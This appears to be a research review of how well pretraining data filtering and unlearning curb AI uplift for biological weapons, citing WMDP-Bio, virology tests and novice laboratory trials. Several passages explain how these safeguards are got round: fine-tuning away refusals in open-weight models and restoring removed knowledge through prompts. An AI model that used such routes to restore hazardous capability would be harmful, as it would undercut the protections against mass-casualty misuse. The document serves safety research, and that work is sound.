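# Data filtering and unlearning as biosecurity safeguards when AI uplift comes from reasoning

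## What filtering and unlearning remove from a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. Training adjusts these numbers using very large amounts of text. That text usually includes virology papers, laboratory methods and histories of biological warfare, and the trained model can answer questions about them.

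In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" that its model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, as a precaution, classed its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering, describes both decisions. Such help is called uplift, which means the difference between what a person can achieve with a model and without it. A person without the model still has textbooks, journals and a search engine, so a model that only repeats what a search would find gives little uplift, however alarming its answer looks.

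Two safeguards are meant to lower uplift by removing knowledge from the model. Pretraining data filtering removes selected documents or words from the text a model first trains on, so the model never learns their content. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge. The knowledge each safeguard can affect depends on the stage of development at which developers apply it.

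### How developers build a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on advanced AI, describes the usual order of model development. Developers first collect data and clean it by removing duplicates and harmful or private material. At this stage they can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pretrain the model on up to trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but tends to continue a text rather than answer a request.

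Midtraining, which many developers call annealing, comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, weighted towards mathematics, code and science. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and then another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. Other developers divide training differently. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Pangu Pro MoE, which was trained on 9.6 trillion tokens of general text, 3 trillion chosen to strengthen reasoning and 0.4 trillion of annealing.

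Midtraining probably teaches a model new knowledge as well as preparing it for reinforcement learning, though accounts differ. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, its purpose is only to prepare the model, by instilling habits such as checking a result, backtracking and splitting a problem into parts. The handbook cites an experiment in which one reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on the Qwen models, whose midtraining was dense in worked reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama, which had lacked such a stage. However, Ettinger and colleagues chose their midtraining data partly to raise scores on general knowledge questions, and O'Brien and colleagues gave extra weight to specialist documents in theirs. A developer who filters the pretraining text but not the midtraining text may therefore let hazardous material back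 in at the stage where the recipe favours specialist sources.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good responses. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs people prefer and penalises the others. The model learns to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning.

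The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, matters most for the question here. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics or coding, and receives a reward for correct answers. Over many attempts it learns to work in long written steps before answering. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and its written steps are its chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability improvements have come increasingly from post-training (everything done after the base model exists) and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

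A model can become far better at working problems out while becoming somewhat worse at recall, meaning stating facts stored in its weights. Ettinger and colleagues compare their reasoning model Olmo 3.1 Think with OLMo 2 Instruct, an earlier model of the same size that answers without a long chain of thought. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the newer model scored 80.6 percent, up from 4.6 for the earlier one. On PopQA, which asks for facts about named people, places and works, it scored 30.9, down from 37.2. The comparison is not clean, because the models also differ in pretraining, and the newer model scored nine points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

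### Where the two safeguards act

Filtering belongs in the preparation of both the pretraining and midtraining text. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The paper also says that discarding whole documents removes good text along with bad, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

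A developer has to commit to filtering before the expensive stages of training begin. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage. A developer who later finds that the filter missed something must repeat much of this work or use another remedy.

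Unlearning starts from a finished model, but its classical definition shows how closely it is related to filtering. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses *D* for the training data, *D_f* for the part to forget and *D_r* for the rest. A training procedure *A* turns the data into weights, *θ = A(D)*. An unlearning procedure *U* turns those weights into new ones, *θ_u = U(θ, D_f)*, using whatever retained data is available. Unlearning is exact when *θ_u* has the same probability distribution as *A(D_r)*, the weights that would have come from training on the retained data alone. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. A perfect filter would also have produced *A(D_r)*, by removing *D_f* before training, so in principle unlearning aims for the same model as filtering.

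In practice, neither filtering nor unlearning fully removes the influence of hazardous data. Filters misclassify some documents. For unlearning, nobody can list all of *D_f*, the data to be forgotten, because a fact about a virus may have reached the model through documents that no one has identified. Unlearning methods for language models therefore work from a sample. They alter the weights so that the model does badly on hazardous text, while penalising any loss of performance on ordinary text. Working from a sample also makes success harder to establish. Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from behavioural suppression, in which a model stops giving an answer but the influence of the data remains recoverable. Neither a refusal nor a change in the weights is enough to prove that the influence has been removed.

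Both safeguards also need a boundary between the forget domain, which is the knowledge to be removed, and the retain domain, which is the knowledge to be left intact. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts expert-level virology in the forget domain and general biology in the retain domain. It mostly leaves defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, out of the forget domain because removing it could harm legitimate users. Any such boundary is contestable, since much of what would help an attacker also helps researchers working on vaccines or gene therapy.

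### Why open weights sharpen the question

Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on their own servers and let users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

A developer with closed weights has other defences. The model can be trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers can inspect each question and answer and block the dangerous ones. However, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, still got past safeguards about half the time. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning helps here too, because a model tricked into complying would still lack the knowledge to be useful. The developer can also limit the damage to science by serving the treated model to the public and the untreated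 one to approved virologists, as Li and colleagues recommend.

When someone downloads a model, the classifiers stay on the developer's servers, and the user can train the refusals away. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language companion to the study by O'Brien and colleagues, notes that people sometimes undo such safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes. The developer also cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as irreversible and the safeguards on them as relatively easy to remove, and it lists reliable unlearning of dangerous capabilities among its research priorities. There is also little time available, since the 2025 update puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

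If knowledge never entered the weights, a user cannot uncover it by removing a refusal and has to add it instead. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training or other alteration that a safeguard withstands before the removed ability returns, and researchers usually measure it in training steps or tokens of text. Recovery cost is the data, computing and money needed to bring the model back to the level of an untreated one. EleutherAI claims resistance rather than robustness. It counts a filter as tamper-resistant if the model still scores below an unfiltered one after the attack, and it does not expect any filter to hold against an unlimited supply of good data. It hopes the barrier will be high enough to stop people who have little such data. The safeguard's value therefore depends partly on who the attacker is, which the developer of an open model cannot control.

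### WMDP-Bio, the usual test

Researchers need to measure a model's hazardous knowledge to tell whether a safeguard has worked, but publishing a test on how to make a weapon would itself be dangerous. They instead use a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge too sensitive to publish. Most studies of filtering and unlearning use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of academics and technical consultants, including specialists from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, released it in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

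The biological part, WMDP-Bio, contains 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues list its six categories: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vector research, and "expanding access", meaning knowledge that could let more people obtain dangerous agents. Li and colleagues chose questions about precursors, neighbours or components of the hazardous material itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question, and two more specialists judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive to release.

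In that screening, the reviewers removed 122 biology questions as sensitive, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the harmless questions track scores on more dangerous ones, but only for factual knowledge, since the private questions came from the same question-writing exercise.

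WMDP-Bio is a closed-book test, so the model answers from its weights, with no text supplied. Models can also answer some of the questions using test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues say that it measures factual knowledge related to biological risk and does not measure the ability to cause harm directly, which may require other capabilities such as interpreting images or using software tools. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) likewise uses WMDP-Bio to test "hazardous-knowledge recall" and a separate test, BioLP-Bench, for finding and correcting mistakes in laboratory protocols.

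Li and colleagues treat a low score on their benchmark as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They don't treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to reason its way from separate facts to the sequence of steps that a weapon would require. They wrote this early in 2024, before reasoning models were common, and reasoning is the ability that developers have since worked hardest to improve. This also casts some doubt on how reassuring a low score is. It is reassuring if a model helps mainly by supplying facts that its user does not have. But in their introduction, Li and colleagues also warn of an AI assistant that could troubleshoot the bottlenecks in a weapons programme, and working out why a laboratory procedure failed and what to change is at least partly a skill.

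Filtering and unlearning remove facts, and the WMDP-Bio benchmark measures how many remain. A model may acquire much of its skill at planning and diagnosis from mathematics, code and ordinary science, which a filter for hazardous biology would leave in the training data. If a misuser would benefit mainly from that skill, does removing the facts still lower uplift, and by how much?

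## The argument that removing facts leaves the danger in place

The argument against filtering and unlearning, for models whose help consists mostly of reasoning, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The uplift that matters comes from planning and troubleshooting.
2. Models learn these skills from harmless science and keep them when a developer removes hazardous facts.
3. A misuser can replace the missing facts by looking them up, by training them back into the model, or by having the model work them out.
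4. Removing the facts therefore lowers the risk very little.

Each premise is at least partly true, but the conclusion follows only if all three hold for the same misuser and the same facts, which is harder to establish.

### Whether the uplift that matters is skill

The main support for this premise is that so much hazardous information is already public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models can instead help novices find and interpret the material faster than with searches alone, advise them by video or audio while they work, and give them some tacit knowledge, the practical expertise that people usually gain only at the laboratory bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, similarly distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from what it calls real uplift, which shows up in laboratory work and depends partly on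 tacit knowledge. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops most would-be attackers, a filter that removes textbook facts takes away something they could have found anyway.

How well this premise holds depends on the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, expects non-experts to get easier access to information but to remain limited by their lack of experimental skill. People with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, which fits the premise well. The premise is a poor fit for an expert from a neighbouring field, who already knows how to run a laboratory and uses the model to fill gaps in knowledge.

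According to an analysis also mentioned in the review, tacit-knowledge barriers are overstated. This claim is usually alarming because it implies that a novice with good instructions could get further than most assessments assume. But it also makes filtering look more useful, since instructions matter more if hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people thought.

Troubleshooting also depends partly on facts, which complicates the argument. The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes models that troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94 percent of the experts tested, "drawing on knowledge considered rare by virologists". The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a similar test, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its troubleshooting questions have answers that only people who have tried the protocol would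 know. To answer its tacit-knowledge questions, an outsider would have to track down the people who wrote the relevant papers or know people in the field.

A model could pass such a test by reasoning from general principles or by recalling the answer from an obscure passage in its training data, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. If the model relied on recall, filtering out the passage could in principle remove the ability, but it is doubtful that a filter would flag an ordinary-looking laboratory tip as hazardous.

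### Whether the skill survives, and what it can do without facts

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that skill will be hard to remove. It treats knowledge as fairly localised information, such as a particular fact. A capability emerges when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, and it has no single location in the weights. A developer can look for the documents that taught a model a fact, but no comparable set teaches it to solve problems, because that ability comes from language understanding and reasoning working together.

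Developers also want to keep these capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments drive scientific progress, but that the same abilities could help someone with minimal expertise recreate a biological threat.

The evidence that general skill survives filtering is fairly good. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in their filtered models, although they tested exam knowledge, reading and common sense rather than laboratory planning. The gpt-oss models provide weaker evidence. OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to a passage of the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). All the models in OpenAI's troubleshooting test still scored above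 63 percent, the score of a strong PhD-level expert, though none reached the expert consensus score of 80. Measuring how much filtering reduced the gpt-oss models' skill would require comparing them with otherwise identical unfiltered models.

Such a comparison exists for hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the safeguards scored 90.5 percent. The filtered model still beat its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and hacking probably depends more on general coding than biological work depends on general science. Even so, the case shows how the improvement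 from one model to the next can more than offset a modest loss from filtering.

Even if reasoning skill survives the removal of facts, the argument is incomplete, because the skill needs knowledge to work on. Medicine is a harmless field in which to examine this. *m1* (2025) tested whether medical models improve when they may reason for longer before answering. They did, but longer reasoning failed to correct wrong knowledge, and some of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge. Larger models gained more from the extra reasoning, which the paper attributes to their richer medical knowledge. *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, provides similar evidence. On questions with a single correct option, reasoning before answering raised scores by 10.67 percentage points where the question required several steps of inference, but by only 4.02 where it tested understanding.

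General reasoning does not always transfer to a new field either. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compared two versions of the same model after medical training. One had previously been trained on worked reasoning in mathematics and code, and it did worse than the other on every medical measure. On most medical benchmarks in the study, accuracy also tracked a model's knowledge more closely than its reasoning.

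These results suggest that reasoning makes the facts a model has more useful but is a poor substitute for the facts it lacks. They come from examinations, where a model gets one attempt. In a laboratory, a person could try the model's suggestion, report what happened and ask again. Repeated attempts would make up for some missing facts but would take time and materials.

### Whether a misuser can replace the facts

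O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use biological information when someone put the relevant text in the prompt. Filtering therefore keeps facts out of a model without removing its ability to understand them. People with suitable data can also train the knowledge back in.

Replacing a removed fact still takes work and can introduce errors. The user or the model first has to realise that the fact is missing. A model that never learned the field may also be worse at noticing that a source is wrong or describes a different problem. Small chances of error add up over a long task. Suppose, for illustration, that a project requires ten looked-up or derived facts and that each has a 90 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Checking the facts would improve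 those odds, but in biology that often means running an experiment.

O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that a misuser who can give the model a search tool could also use that tool directly, so they expect limited uplift. This argument holds if the model only fetches facts, but it is weaker if the model can do something with the results that the person cannot, such as combining them into a plan or diagnosing a failure.

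### A model of uplift with three cases

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that a misuser needs both the relevant facts and the skill to use them:

success = facts × skill

Here *facts* is the chance that a person has the necessary facts, and *skill* is the chance that they complete the work given those facts. The person gets facts from the model or a search, and skill from the model or themselves, using whichever is better in each case. Uplift is still success with the model minus success without it.

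All the numbers below are invented. In each case the unfiltered model supplies facts at 0.9, and filtering cuts this to 0.3 rather than zero because no filter is perfect. Skill with the model's help is 0.6.

| | Case A: only the model has the facts | Case B: the person lacks skill | Case C: the person lacks only facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from a search | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Success without the model | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
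| Success with the unfiltered model | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Success with the filtered model | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Uplift before filtering | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Uplift after filtering | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 |

In Case A, the person cannot get the facts anywhere else, so all success counts as uplift. Filtering reduces uplift by two thirds, from 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

The argument against filtering assumes Case B, in which a search supplies most of the facts but the person's own skill is only 0.1, so the unaided baseline is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After filtering, the person can search for the facts and pass them to the model, whose skill is intact. Success is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and uplift has fallen only from 0.46 to 0.40.

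In Case C, the person is as skilled as the model, at 0.6, but a search finds only 0.3 of what they need. The unfiltered model raises their success from 0.18 to 0.54 by supplying facts. The filtered model supplies no more facts than the search and adds no skill, so its uplift is zero.

Filtering reduces success by an amount equal to skill multiplied by the fall in available facts. This reduction is 0.36 in Cases A and C and 0.06 in Case B. The benefit of filtering therefore depends mainly on whether the misuser can easily get the removed facts elsewhere.

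Under the formula, better reasoning can also make filtering more useful, a point often missing from the argument against filtering. If better reasoning raised skill in Case A from 0.6 to 0.9 and changed nothing else, filtering would reduce success from 0.81 to 0.27 and so prevent more harm than before. Better reasoning weakens a filter only when it also helps to replace the missing facts.

Case B depends heavily on its assumption about searching. If a search supplied facts at 0.4 instead of 0.8, filtering would cut uplift from 0.50 to 0.20. The troubleshooting tests cover knowledge that only people who have tried a protocol tend to have, which is the kind a search is least likely to find. The premise that troubleshooting is the main source of uplift is therefore in some tension with the premise that the missing facts are easy to look up. Case B is most convincing where the facts are in textbooks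 but the person cannot apply them.

Real users probably fall into more than one case. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a critique of unlearning as a policy tool, describes two people trying to make a toxic molecule. One already has a recipe from another source, and the model explains the parts they do not understand, as in Case B. The other lacks one piece of information, harmless in itself, and the model supplies it. This is Case C, unless an ordinary search would have found the missing piece. If so, the model gave little uplift. An expert from a neighbouring field is also close to Case C, while a novice working from published protocols is close to Case B. Case A is probably rare in its pure form, because models learn mostly from documents that people can read too, but it is a fair approximation when the documents exist and the person would never find them.

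Filtering removes about an eighth of the uplift in Case B and all of it in Case C. A trial of an unfiltered model could easily miss this difference, because the uplift it would measure, 0.46 in Case B and 0.36 in Case C, looks similar. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that future trials try to explain how uplift happens rather than concentrate on whether it is statistically significant, which seems right for this reason.

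The model is crude. It treats the facts as a single unit, although some will matter far more than others, and it leaves out materials, equipment and luck. It also assumes that facts and skill are independent, which is false if a skilled enough AI model can work out the facts for itself.

### Working out removed knowledge from first principles

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes this possibility in general terms. It divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In its example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, and a big, striped cat is a tiger. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can restore the missing concept by describing it. The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but the model needs those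 to recognise a zebra.

The mechanism is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a concept or task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Shumailov and colleagues write *M* for the original model, *M̂* for the model after unlearning and *X̂* for the forbidden material, and claim that

*M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*)

In other words, a suitable prompt makes the treated model respond to the forbidden material much as the original did. They stress that this applies even to exact unlearning, which would produce the same model as perfect filtering, so the objection also covers filtering.

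Other critics apply the idea to hazardous subjects. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* observes that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would be excessive. Barez and colleagues expect models to rebuild removed abilities from harmless knowledge, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a security exploit. They also warn that a model may need hazardous knowledge to recognise a hazard, so a model that has lost this knowledge could help a user derive it without detecting the danger. They support these claims more by argument than by testing.

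A simpler version of the objection is that scientists discovered all of this knowledge without a textbook that contained it, so it must be possible to discover it again. A sufficiently capable model should then be able to do so without the removed documents.

The reply is that deriving a fact that is wholly absent may be far harder than recalling it. The tiger is an easy case because it is a matter of definition, and the user supplies the definition. In much of biology, however, how a particular organism behaves depends on its evolutionary history, and general principles often allow several answers. Scientists chose between them through years of experiments, with many failures, so their success does not show that reasoning alone would have been enough.

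O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works poorly against tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. They are more hopeful about filtering out scientific and engineering facts, which are "precise in nature" and which a model learns from only a small subset of its training documents. If they are right, a filter can remove most of the direct evidence for such a fact, and the model would have to infer it through a chain of steps that it cannot check.

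The strength of the objection probably depends on which fact is removed. Reasoning might recover a general technique that resembles a harmless one, but it is much less likely to recover an isolated measurement. In the model above, suppose that skill in Case A rises to 0.9 and that the AI model can now derive enough to raise its facts after filtering from 0.3 to 0.7. Filtering then lowers success only from 0.81 to 0.63. If skill had risen by the same amount but the AI model could not derive the missing facts, the filter would have become more valuable, so the dispute is largely about how much a capable AI model can derive.

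The available experiments suggest that removing knowledge becomes more effective as models grow. The opposite would be expected if larger models were much better at deriving what they had not learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that its method becomes more effective with scale. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a technique that confines each hazardous subject to a removable part of the network, and the gap between models with and without that part widened with model size, up to 5 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and Anthropic measured how well they predicted text, which is weak evidence of what a reasoning model could derive given time. Anthropic also cautions that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. For those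 abilities, a developer would have to remove some legitimate biology as well or accept that the model may still be able to work out what was removed.

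## What tests of people and models say about the source of uplift

If uplift now comes mostly from planning and troubleshooting, a model should still help a person who already has the relevant facts. Hardly anyone has tested this directly. Most studies measure how well models answer difficult biology questions, or how much better people do with a model than without one. Readers then have to infer the source of the benefit from the details.

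### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the evidence most often offered for the premise. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it consists of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio that gauge a person's experimental ability. Specialists wrote the questions, which can include images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones.

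About three dozen leading virologists answered parts of the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, but averaged 22 percent. The model that beat 94 percent of them on questions in their own specialities was OpenAI's o3, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. That was in early 2025, and scores have risen since. The most recent scores here come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users.

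| Who took the test | Score (percent) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet access only | 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Expert virologists without AI | 22 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 55 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 alone | 59 | Anthropic |

The scoring exaggerates the difference in judgement between experts and models. Suppose, for illustration, that every question had five statements and that a test-taker judged each one independently. Someone who judged 74 percent of statements correctly would get the whole question right 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵), while someone who judged 90 percent correctly would do so 59 percent of the time. The models are still well ahead, but they are not two or three times better at telling a good diagnosis from a bad one.

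Small differences between the newest models mean little. Anthropic recently changed the software that runs the test, and the change reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which had scored 59 and 56 under the old version. Mythos 5.1 did no better than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes it as stronger at scientific reasoning. The lack of improvement could mean that the remaining questions depend on knowledge the models lack, or that some questions have disputable answers.

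Open-weight models can also perform well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model, gives results for a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Every model in the comparison scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, above the 31 percent that experts scored in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

### Separating skill from obscure knowledge

Like OpenAI's troubleshooting test, the VCT does not distinguish answers a model reasoned out from answers it recalled. Developers tend to describe the VCT as a test of knowledge. Anthropic lists it as a test of "multimodal virology knowledge", and Reflection AI says it measures "practical virology knowledge".

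The results for people show that the answers are hard to look up. Random guessing would score about 6 percent on a question with four statements and 3 percent on one with five, so the novices with only the internet did hardly better than chance. Even experts, who knew what to search for, got most questions wrong. This suggests that a misuser could not easily replace whatever knowledge the test measures.

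Zhang and colleagues also studied how models helped people. Ten people without a science background answered the written tests, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, worked on coding and long design problems, each with either models or only the internet. Across all the tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Participants most often named explaining concepts (35 percent) and finding information (25 percent) as the most useful help, while only 12 percent named detecting errors.

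AI annotators assessed the participants' written answers without knowing who had used a model. They estimated that access to models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, though the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 67 points. They found no significant change in independent explanation or research. Zhang and colleagues conclude that error correction may explain more of the improvement than the participants thought, which supports the premise. However, correcting an error can also depend on knowing the right answer.

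One of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design problem, was close to an open-book test because Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper that described the underlying method. Participants with only the internet scored 0.58 out of 1, and those who could also use models scored 0.53. This was the only set on which models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of literature search.

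This result is evidence against the premise that uplift comes from reasoning. If models had mainly contributed skill at planning, they should also have helped people who had the paper. The result suggests that much of the models' help on comparable tasks came from finding the right information. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help. A model might still help someone who already has the facts, because the participants may have been poor at using one. On most of the tests, models working alone did better than the novices who consulted them.

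### Novices in a laboratory

A correct written answer does not guarantee a working experiment. To find out whether models help people do laboratory work, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomised trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025, with safety training but no technical instruction.

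The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The available models, which included o3 and, from August, GPT-5, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

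Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five without (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that access to AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a substantial benefit. People with AI were also ahead at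 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped people start tasks and get further through them, even if few finished.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The actual rates were much lower, so a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

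The result does not prove that manual skill was the obstacle, though some of the evidence fits that explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows techniques that are hard to describe in text. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience that lack of practice is a weak barrier, because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills.

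*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the transcripts, examined one part of the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer, which was choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them, or 21 percent, finished the task, which made laboratory work look like the main difficulty. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent.

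This indirectly supports the reasoning premise. The participants already had the sequence data for the choice, and the models failed at analysing it. A model that reasoned better could have helped more without knowing any additional hazardous facts. Rodriguez and colleagues report that several of the mistakes they found no longer occur in 2026 models, which also cope better with poorly written requests.

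Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If better advice had led all of them to a workable choice, and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

The trial does not show how much a 2026 reasoning model would help a novice, and no one appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. This is partly because of timing. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and it proposes a new trial about every six months. METR also points out that such trials measure a model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it. In this trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, which could have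 helped them diagnose a failed experiment.

A future trial could change expert opinion considerably. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a repeat of the study with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect is well above 2.62, the upper end of the 2025 estimate, so reaching it would take a large improvement in models or in the way people use them.

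### Help for novices and help for experts

Trials with novices leave out the people who may be closest to causing serious harm. Anthropic assesses the two groups separately. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if it can stand in for the rare human experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

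As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, but it judges that the model has not reached CB-2. The CB-1 judgement is based partly on tests of the model working without people. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and its VCT score was far above the expert average. These results suggest that the model could plan much of the work for a novice, but the tests did not measure whether a novice could carry out the plan, and the laboratory trial found little benefit at that stage.

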